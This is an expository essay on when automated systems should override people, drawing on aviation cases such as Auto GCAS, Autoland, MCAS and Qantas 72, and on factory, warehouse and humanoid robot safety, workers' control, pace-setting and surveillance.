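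Two and a half years after adopting the rule, NHTSA is also asking for better data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, and the reduction in crashes is large, so the need for better data does not make the rule a mistake. But tougher requirements could increase false braking, because a car has to detect hazards from farther away to stop from 90 mph.

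### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin, and the Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014.

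Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and starts a recovery "at the last instant", according to AFRL. Host writes in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the software first prompts the pilot to act, takes control if there is no response, and gives control back once the aircraft is safe. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

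A simplified calculation shows how late the last instant for intervening can be. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, and the recovery pulls it upwards with a net acceleration of four times gravity. The jet then follows a circular arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres (speed squared divided by acceleration) and loses about 210 metres of height before it levels out. The software can therefore wait until the jet is about 210 metres above the ground, plus a margin for rolling upright and for map errors. Intervening one second earlier would mean taking control 125 metres higher, where a pilot may be diving on purpose. A conscious pilot would almost always have pulled up before the last instant, so inaction at that point is strong evidence that something is wrong.

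AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so one count may be newer. One of the pilots saved was a foreign trainee who lost consciousness in a hard turn and later met the engineers who had tested the system (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). Such interventions were almost certainly right, because an unconscious pilot in a dive cannot recover alone.

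AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes of this kind, but the number of saves cannot confirm that figure without the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The counts also exclude recoveries that pilots did not need. Still, this is a strong case for machine intervention, because the ground does not move and nobody wants to hit it. Few robots have such an easy problem. A robot arm that hands someone a cup has to come close to that person, and no map can show in advance where the person's hand will be.

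### Emergency landing

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes Garmin's Autoland, which can fly and land a small aircraft when its pilot cannot. Anyone on board can start it with a button. It can also start itself after a loss of cabin pressure, a period of unstable flight or a long period without pilot input. It then chooses an airport, announces its plans by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. When it starts itself, it allows about two minutes for someone to cancel before it takes control. A pilot can still cancel it at any time after that with the autopilot disconnect button.

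Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, does not follow instructions from the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners carry, and will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway, so air traffic controllers have to clear the way. These limits are acceptable when nobody would otherwise be flying the aircraft, but would be unacceptable on an ordinary flight.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland, and the system had one recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver.

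The pilots were conscious throughout. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, stated that they "consciously elected" to leave the system on and were ready to take over. Its reasons, quoted by FlightGlobal, included cloud, ice, mountains and not knowing why the pressure had failed. The company also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", meaning that the pilots could have taken control back but could not have kept part of the help. This account of the decision comes from the employer, which has an interest in how the decision looks. ABC News (2025) reported that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

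Autoland landed the aircraft safely but was wrong about the crew. Niles notes in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over* that the system broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The trigger was still sensible, since a loss of pressure at that height can make pilots pass out within minutes. A home robot that calls an ambulance whenever its user stops responding would make similar errors, so it should give the user a chance to answer first.

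One success shows very little about how often the system would fail. A system that landed safely only one time in 20 could still succeed on its first attempt. Garmin's test flights and the regulators' approval are much better reasons to trust the system, though tests cannot reproduce every emergency. The count of one also leaves out any occasion when the system started by mistake and somebody cancelled it within the two minutes.

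Passengers have landed aircraft without such a system. On 4 October 2024, the 78-year-old pilot of an older King Air, a C90A, had a cardiac arrest at about 20,000 feet on the way from Nevada to California. The passenger had no pilot's certificate, according to *NTSB*, Wilder's (2026) article on the final investigation report. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* says the passenger tried to resuscitate the pilot, then called controllers, who helped with navigation and the controls. AIN's *Passenger Lands King Air C90 After Pilot Medical Issue* (2024) reported that the aircraft landed at Bakersfield and ran off the runway onto grass. The pilot died, but the passenger was unhurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

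The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2009 flight in Florida describes another passenger who landed a King Air with controllers' help after the pilot became incapacitated. Passengers are surely less reliable than Autoland, although counting these cases would make them look equally reliable. The comparison mainly shows how much the passenger had to do, since with Autoland a passenger could press one button and go on with the resuscitation.

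### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, which Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliner, has the worst record. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

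The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the captain, and later the first officer, tried to bring it up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157.

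Both crews could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column that moved the stabiliser back, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Boeing had limited each activation to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement but had not limited the total. If MCAS moved the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot undid only 1.5, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of place after three rounds.

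Pilots could stop MCAS for good with a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight used them and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the next crew had to work out what was happening while the same faulty sensor set off several warnings. Boeing and the FAA issued instructions after that crash, and the Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. But by then their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand with the backup wheel. Flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on to help them, and that MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

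Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Uber made much the same mistake with its test car in Tempe.

Authorities grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. In the revised design, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it moves the stabiliser only as far as pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

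### Qantas Flight 72

Passengers on Qantas Flight 72 were injured even though the aircraft used more than one sensor. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down, and it did so again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many by hitting the ceiling.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause to one of three units that supplied the flight computers with data, which had begun to send brief false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. The computers compared the three units' values, and when one value jumped, they used an earlier one for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. The computers then acted as if the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down to prevent it.

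The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once. This had no effect at first, so the intervention was briefly a hard protection, but then the aircraft responded. The crew knew the aircraft had such protections, but they had no reason to expect one in level flight and no quick way to turn it off. They diverted to a nearby airfield and landed safely.

The Bureau's final report says that this was the only known case of the flaw causing such a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. By that measure the protections had a very good record, even before Airbus corrected the software. The 737 MAX, by comparison, had two fatal crashes in less than two years of service. A fair assessment would also count the stalls that the Airbus protections prevented, but nobody can do that reliably, because pilots may fly differently when they know the aircraft will protect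 them.

### Wheelchairs and surgical robots

A powered wheelchair that will not move towards an obstacle works much like a car that brakes automatically, but its user has more reasons to get close to things. Suppose a chair 65 centimetres wide has to go through a doorway 80 centimetres wide. If the chair is centred, it has 7.5 centimetres to spare on each side. Software that stops the chair whenever anything comes within 10 centimetres will block it at that doorway every time, although the sensors have measured the distances correctly. The user would call every one of these stops a wrong intervention, even though an engineer might record them as correct detections.

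The chair can make fewer of these errors if it slows down before deciding whether to stop. Suppose its software takes a tenth of a second to react and the chair then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second it needs 35 centimetres to stop, so it has to decide early whether its user is about to hit a desk or wants to sit at it. At 0.3 metres per second it needs only about 5 centimetres. Slowing down is a milder intervention than stopping, and it gives the user time to make their intention clear. The chair would also need an override for deliberate contact, such as pushing a door open with the footrest.

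The evidence on wheelchairs does not yet allow a comparison with cars. The CoNav Chair trial, for example, measured usability among people without impairments, which is little help in estimating how often a chair would wrongly block someone who had to use it all day.

Surgical robots that keep tools away from certain tissue have an easier task in one respect, because the surgeon approves the boundary beforehand. In some knee operations, the surgeon plans the cuts on a scan and then guides a saw or cutter mounted on a robot arm. The arm moves freely inside the planned region and resists or stops at its boundary. This protection is strict while the arm is in use, but the surgeon can put the robot aside and finish by hand. A saw that stops in the wrong place usually does no harm.

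In a small randomised trial that Justin Cobb and colleagues published in 2006, a robot of this kind, the Acrobot, helped surgeons to replace part of the knee. The leg's alignment was within two degrees of the plan in all 13 operations with the robot, and in 6 of the 15 without it. This shows that the fence can make cuts more accurate. It doesn't show whether patients were better off years later, or how often the robot blocked a cut that the surgeon was right to want.

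The robot positions the fence by matching the scan to the patient's leg at the start of the operation. If that match is off by 3 millimetres, the fence is too, and the robot will block some correct cuts and allow some wrong ones. The surgeon may trust the fence anyway because it feels so firm. Bone keeps its shape, but a fence around a blood vessel would have to move as the patient breathes and as the surgeon pulls on the tissue, which makes both kinds of error more likely.

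### What the better records have in common

| System | When it acts | What it relies on | The person's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Shortly before a collision, for a few seconds | Cameras, radar or both | Usually steering or accelerating |
| Ground-collision avoidance | At the last instant, until the aircraft is safe | Position data and a terrain map | An override |
| Autoland | After a delay for cancelling, until landing | Cabin pressure, unstable flight, an inactive pilot or a button | One button, at any time |
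| Original MCAS | Again and again while the reading stayed high | One sensor | A brief interruption, or switches that left only a hand wheel |
| A330 protection in 2008 | As soon as the computers accepted false data | Three units, with a flaw in how the software compared them | None that worked at first |

Acting late seems to matter most, because it reduces false detections and gives the person as much time as possible to act first. But the machine must still be able to prevent the harm at the last moment, which a fighter jet can do better than a loaded lorry. Acting briefly limits the damage from an error only if the action is also gentle. The automatic protection on Flight 72 took over for a couple of seconds and still injured more than 100 people. A robot arm that jerks away from a suspected collision could hurt the person it is feeding just as quickly.

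Autoland shows that an intervention can last a long time and still be acceptable. Its two-minute delay lets an alert crew cancel before anything happens, which helps prevent unneeded takeovers, as acting late does in the other systems. Autoland may be a better comparison for a home robot than emergency braking, since many of the emergencies the robot would handle, such as a user who has stopped responding, allow at least a few seconds to ask a question.

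The main evidence for independent sensors is the failures. MCAS would not have acted on either fatal flight if it had compared both sensors and stayed off when they disagreed. Flight 72 shows that the comparison also needs testing, including with faults that come and go. For an assistive arm, a camera and a force sensor in the wrist would be more independent than two cameras, because the same glare or splash of soup could blind both cameras.

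Disclosure also matters, because people can't use an override if they don't know which system is acting against them. The Lion Air captain had switches that would have stopped MCAS, but no description of the system to help him choose them. MCAS had been disclosed by the time of the Ethiopian flight, but that crew still crashed. A good override has to work in the conditions that a wrong intervention creates, including high speed, several alarms and a frightened operator. It should also stay in force until the person cancels it. A wheelchair user who has overridden a false stop at a doorway, for example, should not have to do so again every five seconds.

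These lessons come from a handful of systems whose outcomes are well known, and Boeing changed several features of MCAS at once, so they can't show how much each feature contributes. The lessons are still a reasonable basis for design, because in each case investigators or engineers can explain how the feature made a difference.

### Counting wrong interventions

None of these records gives the share of interventions that were wrong. MITRE counts crashes, the Air Force counts saves and NHTSA receives complaints. To answer the question directly, companies would have to publish how often each system intervened, how often there was a real danger, what the person did and whether the intervention caused harm. They would also have to publish how many hours or miles the machines were in use. MITRE's partnership is considering adding data sent by the cars, which could supply some of this information.

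Even with complete logs, it can be hard to tell whether an intervention was right. If a car brakes and no crash follows, either the braking prevented a crash or there was never going to be one. Reviewers can watch the video, but they will disagree about cases where the driver might still have braked. The problem is smaller for ground-collision avoidance, because a diving jet's path is easier to predict than what a pedestrian or another driver will do.

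Researchers can test the software without giving it control. It records each moment when it would have stepped in, and the researchers then check whether the person got into trouble. Suppose 20 wheelchair users each make 50 close approaches a day to doors, desks and people, for a total of 30,000 approaches in 30 days. If the software would have wrongly stopped one approach in 1,000, the researchers should find about 30 false stops, enough to estimate the rate roughly and see which places cause them. They would probably record too few real collisions to measure the benefit, and they would not learn how people drive once they know that the chair will stop for them. But the false stops would not affect the users, and the designers could correct the worst of them before giving the software control.

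## Robots and workers: who can stop the machine, and who sets the pace

In a factory or warehouse, the person a robot might hurt often has little control over it. A worker at the next bench, for example, may have only a stop button. The employer decides what work the robot does. An integrator, the company that installs the robot and connects it to other machines, sets its speed and stopping distances. A remote operator may steer the robot when it gets stuck.

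Two of the four views are therefore ambiguous in the workplace. If a human should make the final decision, that human could be the worker or a manager in another room. If the user should set the terms, the worker may get no say, because OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, uses "user" to mean the employer in its technical manual on robots.

### Stopping a factory robot

An emergency stop is a button that halts the robot whatever it is doing. It helps only if somebody sees the danger in time, can reach the button and knows what it does. In 1981 a robot arm in a Japanese plant crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had climbed over its safety fence. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that opening the fence would have cut the power, but that his colleagues did not know this and could not help him.

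A gate switch or a sensor triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close, so the stop does not depend on anyone's reactions. Because it interrupts the robot's production program and does not override the worker, even people who want humans to have final authority have little reason to object.

The restart can still be dangerous. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor signalled that the path was clear, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker. A robot should restart by itself only if its sensors can confirm that nobody is within reach.

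Someone teaching a robot new movements may have to stand beside it with the motors on. They hold a three-position enabling switch, often built into the handheld control. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. The robot must also move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

In this case the person at risk has control. OSHA's manual also defines a "single point of control", which means an operator can start the robot from only one place and nobody elsewhere can override it. With that arrangement, a remote operator could not start an arm while a technician was standing next to it with the switch.

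### Speed and distance

Fences take up space and keep people from working with the robot. Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors that measure how far away people are, so that the robot slows down as someone approaches and stops before they can touch it. The minimum distance is the sum of four parts:

distance = person's movement + robot's movement before it brakes + braking distance + safety margin.

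Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety standards commonly assume, while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.20 metres for sensor errors and outstretched hands, the system must begin to react by the time the person is 1.09 metres away. The table gives the distance for other speeds, assuming the same reaction time and braking rate.

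| Robot's speed | Person's movement | Robot's movement, including braking | Margin | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 2.12 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.20 m | 0.51 m |

A robot that slows down early can therefore keep working with someone nearby. But the calculated distance protects people only if they move no faster than assumed. If the worker ran at 3 metres per second, the robot in the example would need 1.65 metres, and a worker hurrying to meet a target is more likely to run.

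### Limits on force

Some robots may touch people while moving if the contact is too gentle to injure them. The robot can be light and weak, or have joint sensors that stop it when it meets resistance. The force limits depend on the body part and whether the person can move away. A 2016 technical specification allowed 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, on a hand trapped against a surface, and twice that in a brief collision with a hand free to move. Robots are to avoid any contact with the face, temples or throat.

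These limits apply to the whole job, not just the arm. An arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can cause a serious injury with a knife. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, therefore refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", according to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. Many systems combine distance and force limits, so the robot works fast when alone and, when somebody comes near, slows to a speed at which contact would be safe.

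### Who has to make the robot safe

The first part of the new standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because its dangers depend partly on the tool it holds and the place where it works. The second part covers installation and has grown from 72 pages to 223. ANSI says the new edition spells out safety functions that the old one only implied, and counts cyberattacks as a safety risk. For example, an intruder who can raise a robot's speed limit can make the distance calculation wrong without touching a sensor.

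The American version, published in October 2025, has a third part on employers' duties. In September 2026 the same trade association completed a similar series for mobile robots (Automation World, *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*, 2026). None of these standards covers the assistive arms discussed earlier, since ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots and aids for people with physical impairments.

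Workers have less say in how a robot is set up than the integrator or employer. OSHA says the integrator must complete a risk assessment before the robot starts work, and recommends including affected workers in it. The employer must then keep the installation safe, for example by checking that nobody has changed the settings. A worker may therefore be able to stop the robot but not to decide how fast it moves or how close it comes to people.

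The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to fit emergency stops to most machines and to ensure that machines that learn stay within a defined task and space. Software that performs a safety function must record its safety decisions, and the records must be kept for a year so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. Designers must also consider psychological stress when people share a space with machines, and avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. These duties fall on the manufacturer, so an employer can still buy a machine with an adjustable pace and set a target that only the fastest setting can meet.

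### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power is normally the surest way to make a machine safe, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright and can fall without it. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give the average humanoid's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms, and warn that a failing robot could trap anyone beneath it.

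If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second, nearly 30 times the speed limit for teaching a robot by hand. Real robots bend at the knees and hips, so most falls would be slower. The robot could still land on someone standing 1.09 metres away, which was enough distance for the robot in the example.

Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a walking warehouse robot called Digit. One version relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and it fell over when communication with the controller failed. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company then put a safety computer inside the robot. The company also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest and then cuts the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and a category 2 stop leaves it on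 afterwards. The category 1 stop lets Digit halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This requires the motors, battery and balance software to be working. If the robot is already stumbling when a worker presses the stop button, it may not stop gently.

BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility helped propose a new standard to fill this gap. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It deals with the robot itself, both in its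 intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer could foresee, and a second part would cover installation. It is still a committee draft, so the requirements may change.

The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It would not cover a humanoid steered entirely by a remote worker, although that robot could fall on someone just as hard as one the draft covers.

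### The robot that kneels

In September 2026 Agility presented Digit 5, a robot intended to work near people without the barriers that earlier models required. When its sensors detect a person, it moves away, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling reduces how far it can fall if it loses power. The robot also uses lights and sounds to signal that it is about to move.

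Agility's chief executive says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company has solved the problem of robots working safely near people, but this is the manufacturer's assessment, and the robot will not ship until 2027. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged robots are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but the hours its Digit robots worked behind barriers provide little evidence of how safe a Digit would be without barriers.

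Kneeling could also affect how people are allowed to move. If a worker walks past every two minutes and the robot loses 20 seconds each time, it loses ten minutes of every hour. An employer might respond by giving the robot a different aisle, or by telling workers to stay out of its way even though the robot already yields to them.

Agility is also working with a safety company, FORT Robotics, on a pendant that stops a robot remotely. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes it as a device for a "human manager". The pendant is useful if a robot misbehaves where nobody can reach it. But a worker next to the robot will usually notice the danger first and should also have a way to stop it.

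### When permission is withdrawn

A robot may have to stop even when nothing is wrong with it, for example if a supervisor cancels a job or a company suspends a remote operator's access while the robot is carrying out that operator's command. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that withdrawn authorisation differs from a fault or a hazard, because a robot can lose permission to perform an action that is still safe. Stopping that action halfway can create a new danger.

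Gill-Lakhowal wants companies to approve an exit state for each action in advance. An exit state is more specific than a fallback state, because the right exit depends on how far the robot has got. For example, a Digit that loses permission while reaching for a bin can withdraw its hands. If it is already holding the bin, it should put the bin down on the nearest free surface. If half the bin is on a conveyor, finishing the movement may be safest, even though the robot would continue for two seconds without permission.

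Companies can test these exit plans by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the robot does with what they approved. They should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit. The proposal is sensible, but an emergency stop must override the exit plan. If a worker's sleeve is caught, the robot must stop pulling, even if the plan calls for it to finish the movement.

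### What the injury records show

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a problem. One of the system's one-ton transfer vehicles was still running, and its arm crushed him from behind. Nobody found his body for half an hour. He had no control over the machine, and it did not stop when he entered its space.

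Accounts of such deaths can differ on who was at fault. Posch describes a 1984 accident in which a worker crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. OSHA describes what appears to be the same accident and lists as possible causes a barrier he could cross without the robot stopping and a badly placed post that the robot pinned him against. Both accounts may be true, but OSHA's is more useful for prevention, because an employer can move a post more reliably than it can stop people from taking shortcuts.

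Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for robot-related deaths and found 41 between 1992 and 2017. The robot was stationary in 83 per cent of them, and in 78 per cent a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Many of these happened during maintenance. The search relied on keywords, so it may have missed deaths. The study gives no death rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots, and its data end before companies began to use walking robots.

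Deaths are too rare to show whether robots make work safer overall. Rania Gihleb and colleagues compared US regions that had adopted industrial robots to different degrees. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. Regions with more exposure had more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs or alcohol, perhaps because people lost jobs or feared losing them. In German data that followed individual workers, robots reduced the physical demands of work by 4 per cent and disability by 5 per cent, with no significant effect on mental health. These are effects on whole regions or industries, so they include dangerous jobs that disappeared as well as jobs that became safer.

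### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's robots bring shelves to workers, who no longer have to walk to them. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal reported, from internal records of 150 Amazon warehouses, that serious injuries were about 50 per cent more common at warehouses with robots between 2016 and 2019. Amazon has since reported that in 2022 its sites with robots had 15 per cent fewer recordable injuries, and 18 per cent fewer injuries that led to lost working time, than those without robots. The two comparisons cover different years and use different measures, and neither shows how many injuries the same buildings would have had without robots.

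A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran may explain part of the disagreement, because an employer and a union could both quote its results accurately. The researchers found that robots at Amazon's warehouses were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more of the less severe ones. At those rates, a warehouse that had 20 severe and 80 less severe injuries a year before it got robots would then have 12 severe and about 142 less severe injuries, so the total would rise by about half.

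### The case for using robots

Employers can point to the physical work that robots take over. A person who lifts a 16-kilogram bin once a minute for eight hours moves more than seven and a half tonnes. Digit 5 can lift 23 kilograms, which is also the most that the US safety institute's lifting guideline allows a person to lift under ideal conditions, and warehouse conditions are rarely ideal. Robots can also paint, weld and handle hot metal, which spares workers from fumes and burns. Giving workers more control over how they lift is a poor substitute for having a robot do the lifting.

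Most of the expected benefits of humanoid robots have yet to appear. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only about 30 per cent went into real-world work. The first humanoids that most employers can buy will do specific tasks that are unsafe or hard to staff. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months. Such deployments cover one task in one controlled area, so they cannot yet show whether humanoids reduce injuries across a workplace.

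### Who sets the pace

Removing the walking from a job can leave the worker doing more reaching and twisting. Reveal reported that Amazon's pickers, who take items off the shelves, had previously handled about 100 items an hour, and that targets at robotic warehouses rose to as many as 400, or one every nine seconds. A US Senate committee's majority staff reported in 2024 that an internal Amazon study had put the limit for avoiding extra injury risk at 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift. If each item took one movement, a worker picking 400 an hour would reach that limit in less than five hours. Amazon disputed the report's conclusions.

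OSHA lists time pressure among the causes of robot accidents, because people who feel rushed may miss a shutdown step or fail to see a colleague. A robot can create this pressure even when it stays within its safety speed limit. If it delivers a new shelf the moment the worker finishes the last one, the worker loses the short pause that walking between shelves used to provide.

This also affects workers' dignity. A worker who accepts a job agrees to follow many instructions, so an employer does not wrong them simply by organising the work. But workers have reason to object if a machine records a failure whenever they go to the toilet or rest a sore shoulder. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to disclose their quotas, and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or following safety rules.

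Surveys suggest that many people work at a pace set by technology, though few of them work with robots. In a 2022 survey of more than 27,000 workers by the EU's workplace safety agency, 52 per cent said that digital technology determined the speed of their work, and 19 per cent said that it reduced their autonomy. In a University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, published in 2023, 41 per cent said they had been injured while working there. Workers with complaints may have been more willing to answer, and the injury figure covers warehouses with and without robots.

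Milena Nikolova and colleagues studied 14 industries in 20 European countries and estimated that doubling the number of robots reduced workers' sense of meaning by 0.9 per cent and their autonomy by about 1 per cent. These effects are small, but the number of robots in some industries could grow many times over.

People are sometimes willing to let a machine assign their work. At MIT, Matthew Gombolay and colleagues had people assemble kits in teams with another person and a robot. The teams worked most efficiently when software assigned all the tasks, and participants preferred this to having a human colleague assign them. But the experiment was short, and nobody's wages depended on it. People may welcome software that coordinates their team but resent it if it raises their targets every month.

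### Monitoring through the robot's sensors

A robot that slows down near people has to detect them, and a fleet of such robots may cover most of a warehouse. The cameras that prevent collisions could also record who stopped to talk or who was slow to return from a break. In the European survey, 37 per cent of respondents said that digital technology increased surveillance at work. Researchers have paid less attention to surveillance than to collisions. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

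A robot can monitor its distance from a person without identifying them. A manufacturer could therefore design the robot to process images on board and delete them within seconds, keeping only a short recording around each stop or collision. Investigators need those recordings, and so may an injured worker who has to show what the robot did. If supervisors can also use the recordings to measure productivity, workers will have a reason to avoid the robot's sensors, which would make them less safe.

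### Stopping the line without penalty

A worker who presses a stop button may be marked as slow. Suppose the target is 300 items an hour and restarting the robot takes four minutes. The worker falls 20 items behind, and software that counts only completed items will record the delay as slow work. After two or three such stops in a shift, the worker may decide to reach around the moving arm instead of stopping it.

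Toyota's factories have long had a cord that any worker can pull to report a problem. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they cannot solve it quickly. According to a press comparison from 2007, workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Kentucky and about twice a week at a Ford plant in Michigan. The difference suggests that installing a cord is not enough to make people use it. Most pulls concern quality, so the counts are weak evidence about injuries.

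In the US, employers may not punish a worker who refuses a task because of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, if there is no time to call an inspector and the employer will not fix the danger. EU law similarly protects workers who leave their post in serious and imminent danger. These rules suit emergencies better than the ordinary case of a robot that seems to be moving oddly. For that case, employers could avoid counting the time a robot is stopped against a worker's targets, and not discipline anyone who stops it in good faith, even if nothing turns out to be wrong. A few people might stop the robot to get a rest, but if many do, the pace is probably too fast.

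### Losing skills

Robots can take away the practice that people need to do a job well or to take over when the robot fails, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. Matthew Beane, who spent two years observing surgical training, found that trainees got much less practice when the operation used a robot. An experienced surgeon needs another person's help in open surgery but can do nearly everything alone with a robot. Most trainees watched, and the few who became skilled often did so by practising in unapproved ways.

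Robots do not inevitably deskill workers. They harmed every aspect of work that Nikolova and colleagues studied except workers' sense of competence. This may be because people learned to program or repair the machines, or because less skilled workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the data. Feeling competent also doesn't show that a worker can still do the task by hand. An employer who wants workers to be able to take over from a robot should pay them to practise the task.

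### Remote operators are workers too

The Japanese company Telexistence has robots that restock drinks in convenience stores. When a robot drops a can, somebody in Manila may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to make the robot pick it up. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that about 60 people did this work for a contractor, and that each monitored around 50 robots and earned the equivalent of 250 to 315 US dollars a month. The robots needed help about 4 per cent of the time. Some operators said the headsets made them dizzy.

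How much work a four per cent failure rate creates for the operator depends on how many items the robots move. Suppose each of the 50 robots moves 40 items an hour, and every failure takes 30 seconds to fix. The operator then has 80 failures an hour and spends 40 minutes of each hour steering robots in different shops, each with a different can in a different place. If the shops get twice as busy, the operator has 80 minutes of work to do every hour. The operator will then hurry, and the limits on how fast a remote operator can react are already tight.

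The EU's Machinery Regulation sets conditions for supervising autonomous mobile machines. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine moves, directly or through cameras, and must receive warnings of danger. The supervisory controls may only start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position. These rules should prevent a supervisor from moving a machine without seeing where it is going, but they don't specify how many machines one person may supervise or when that person gets a break.

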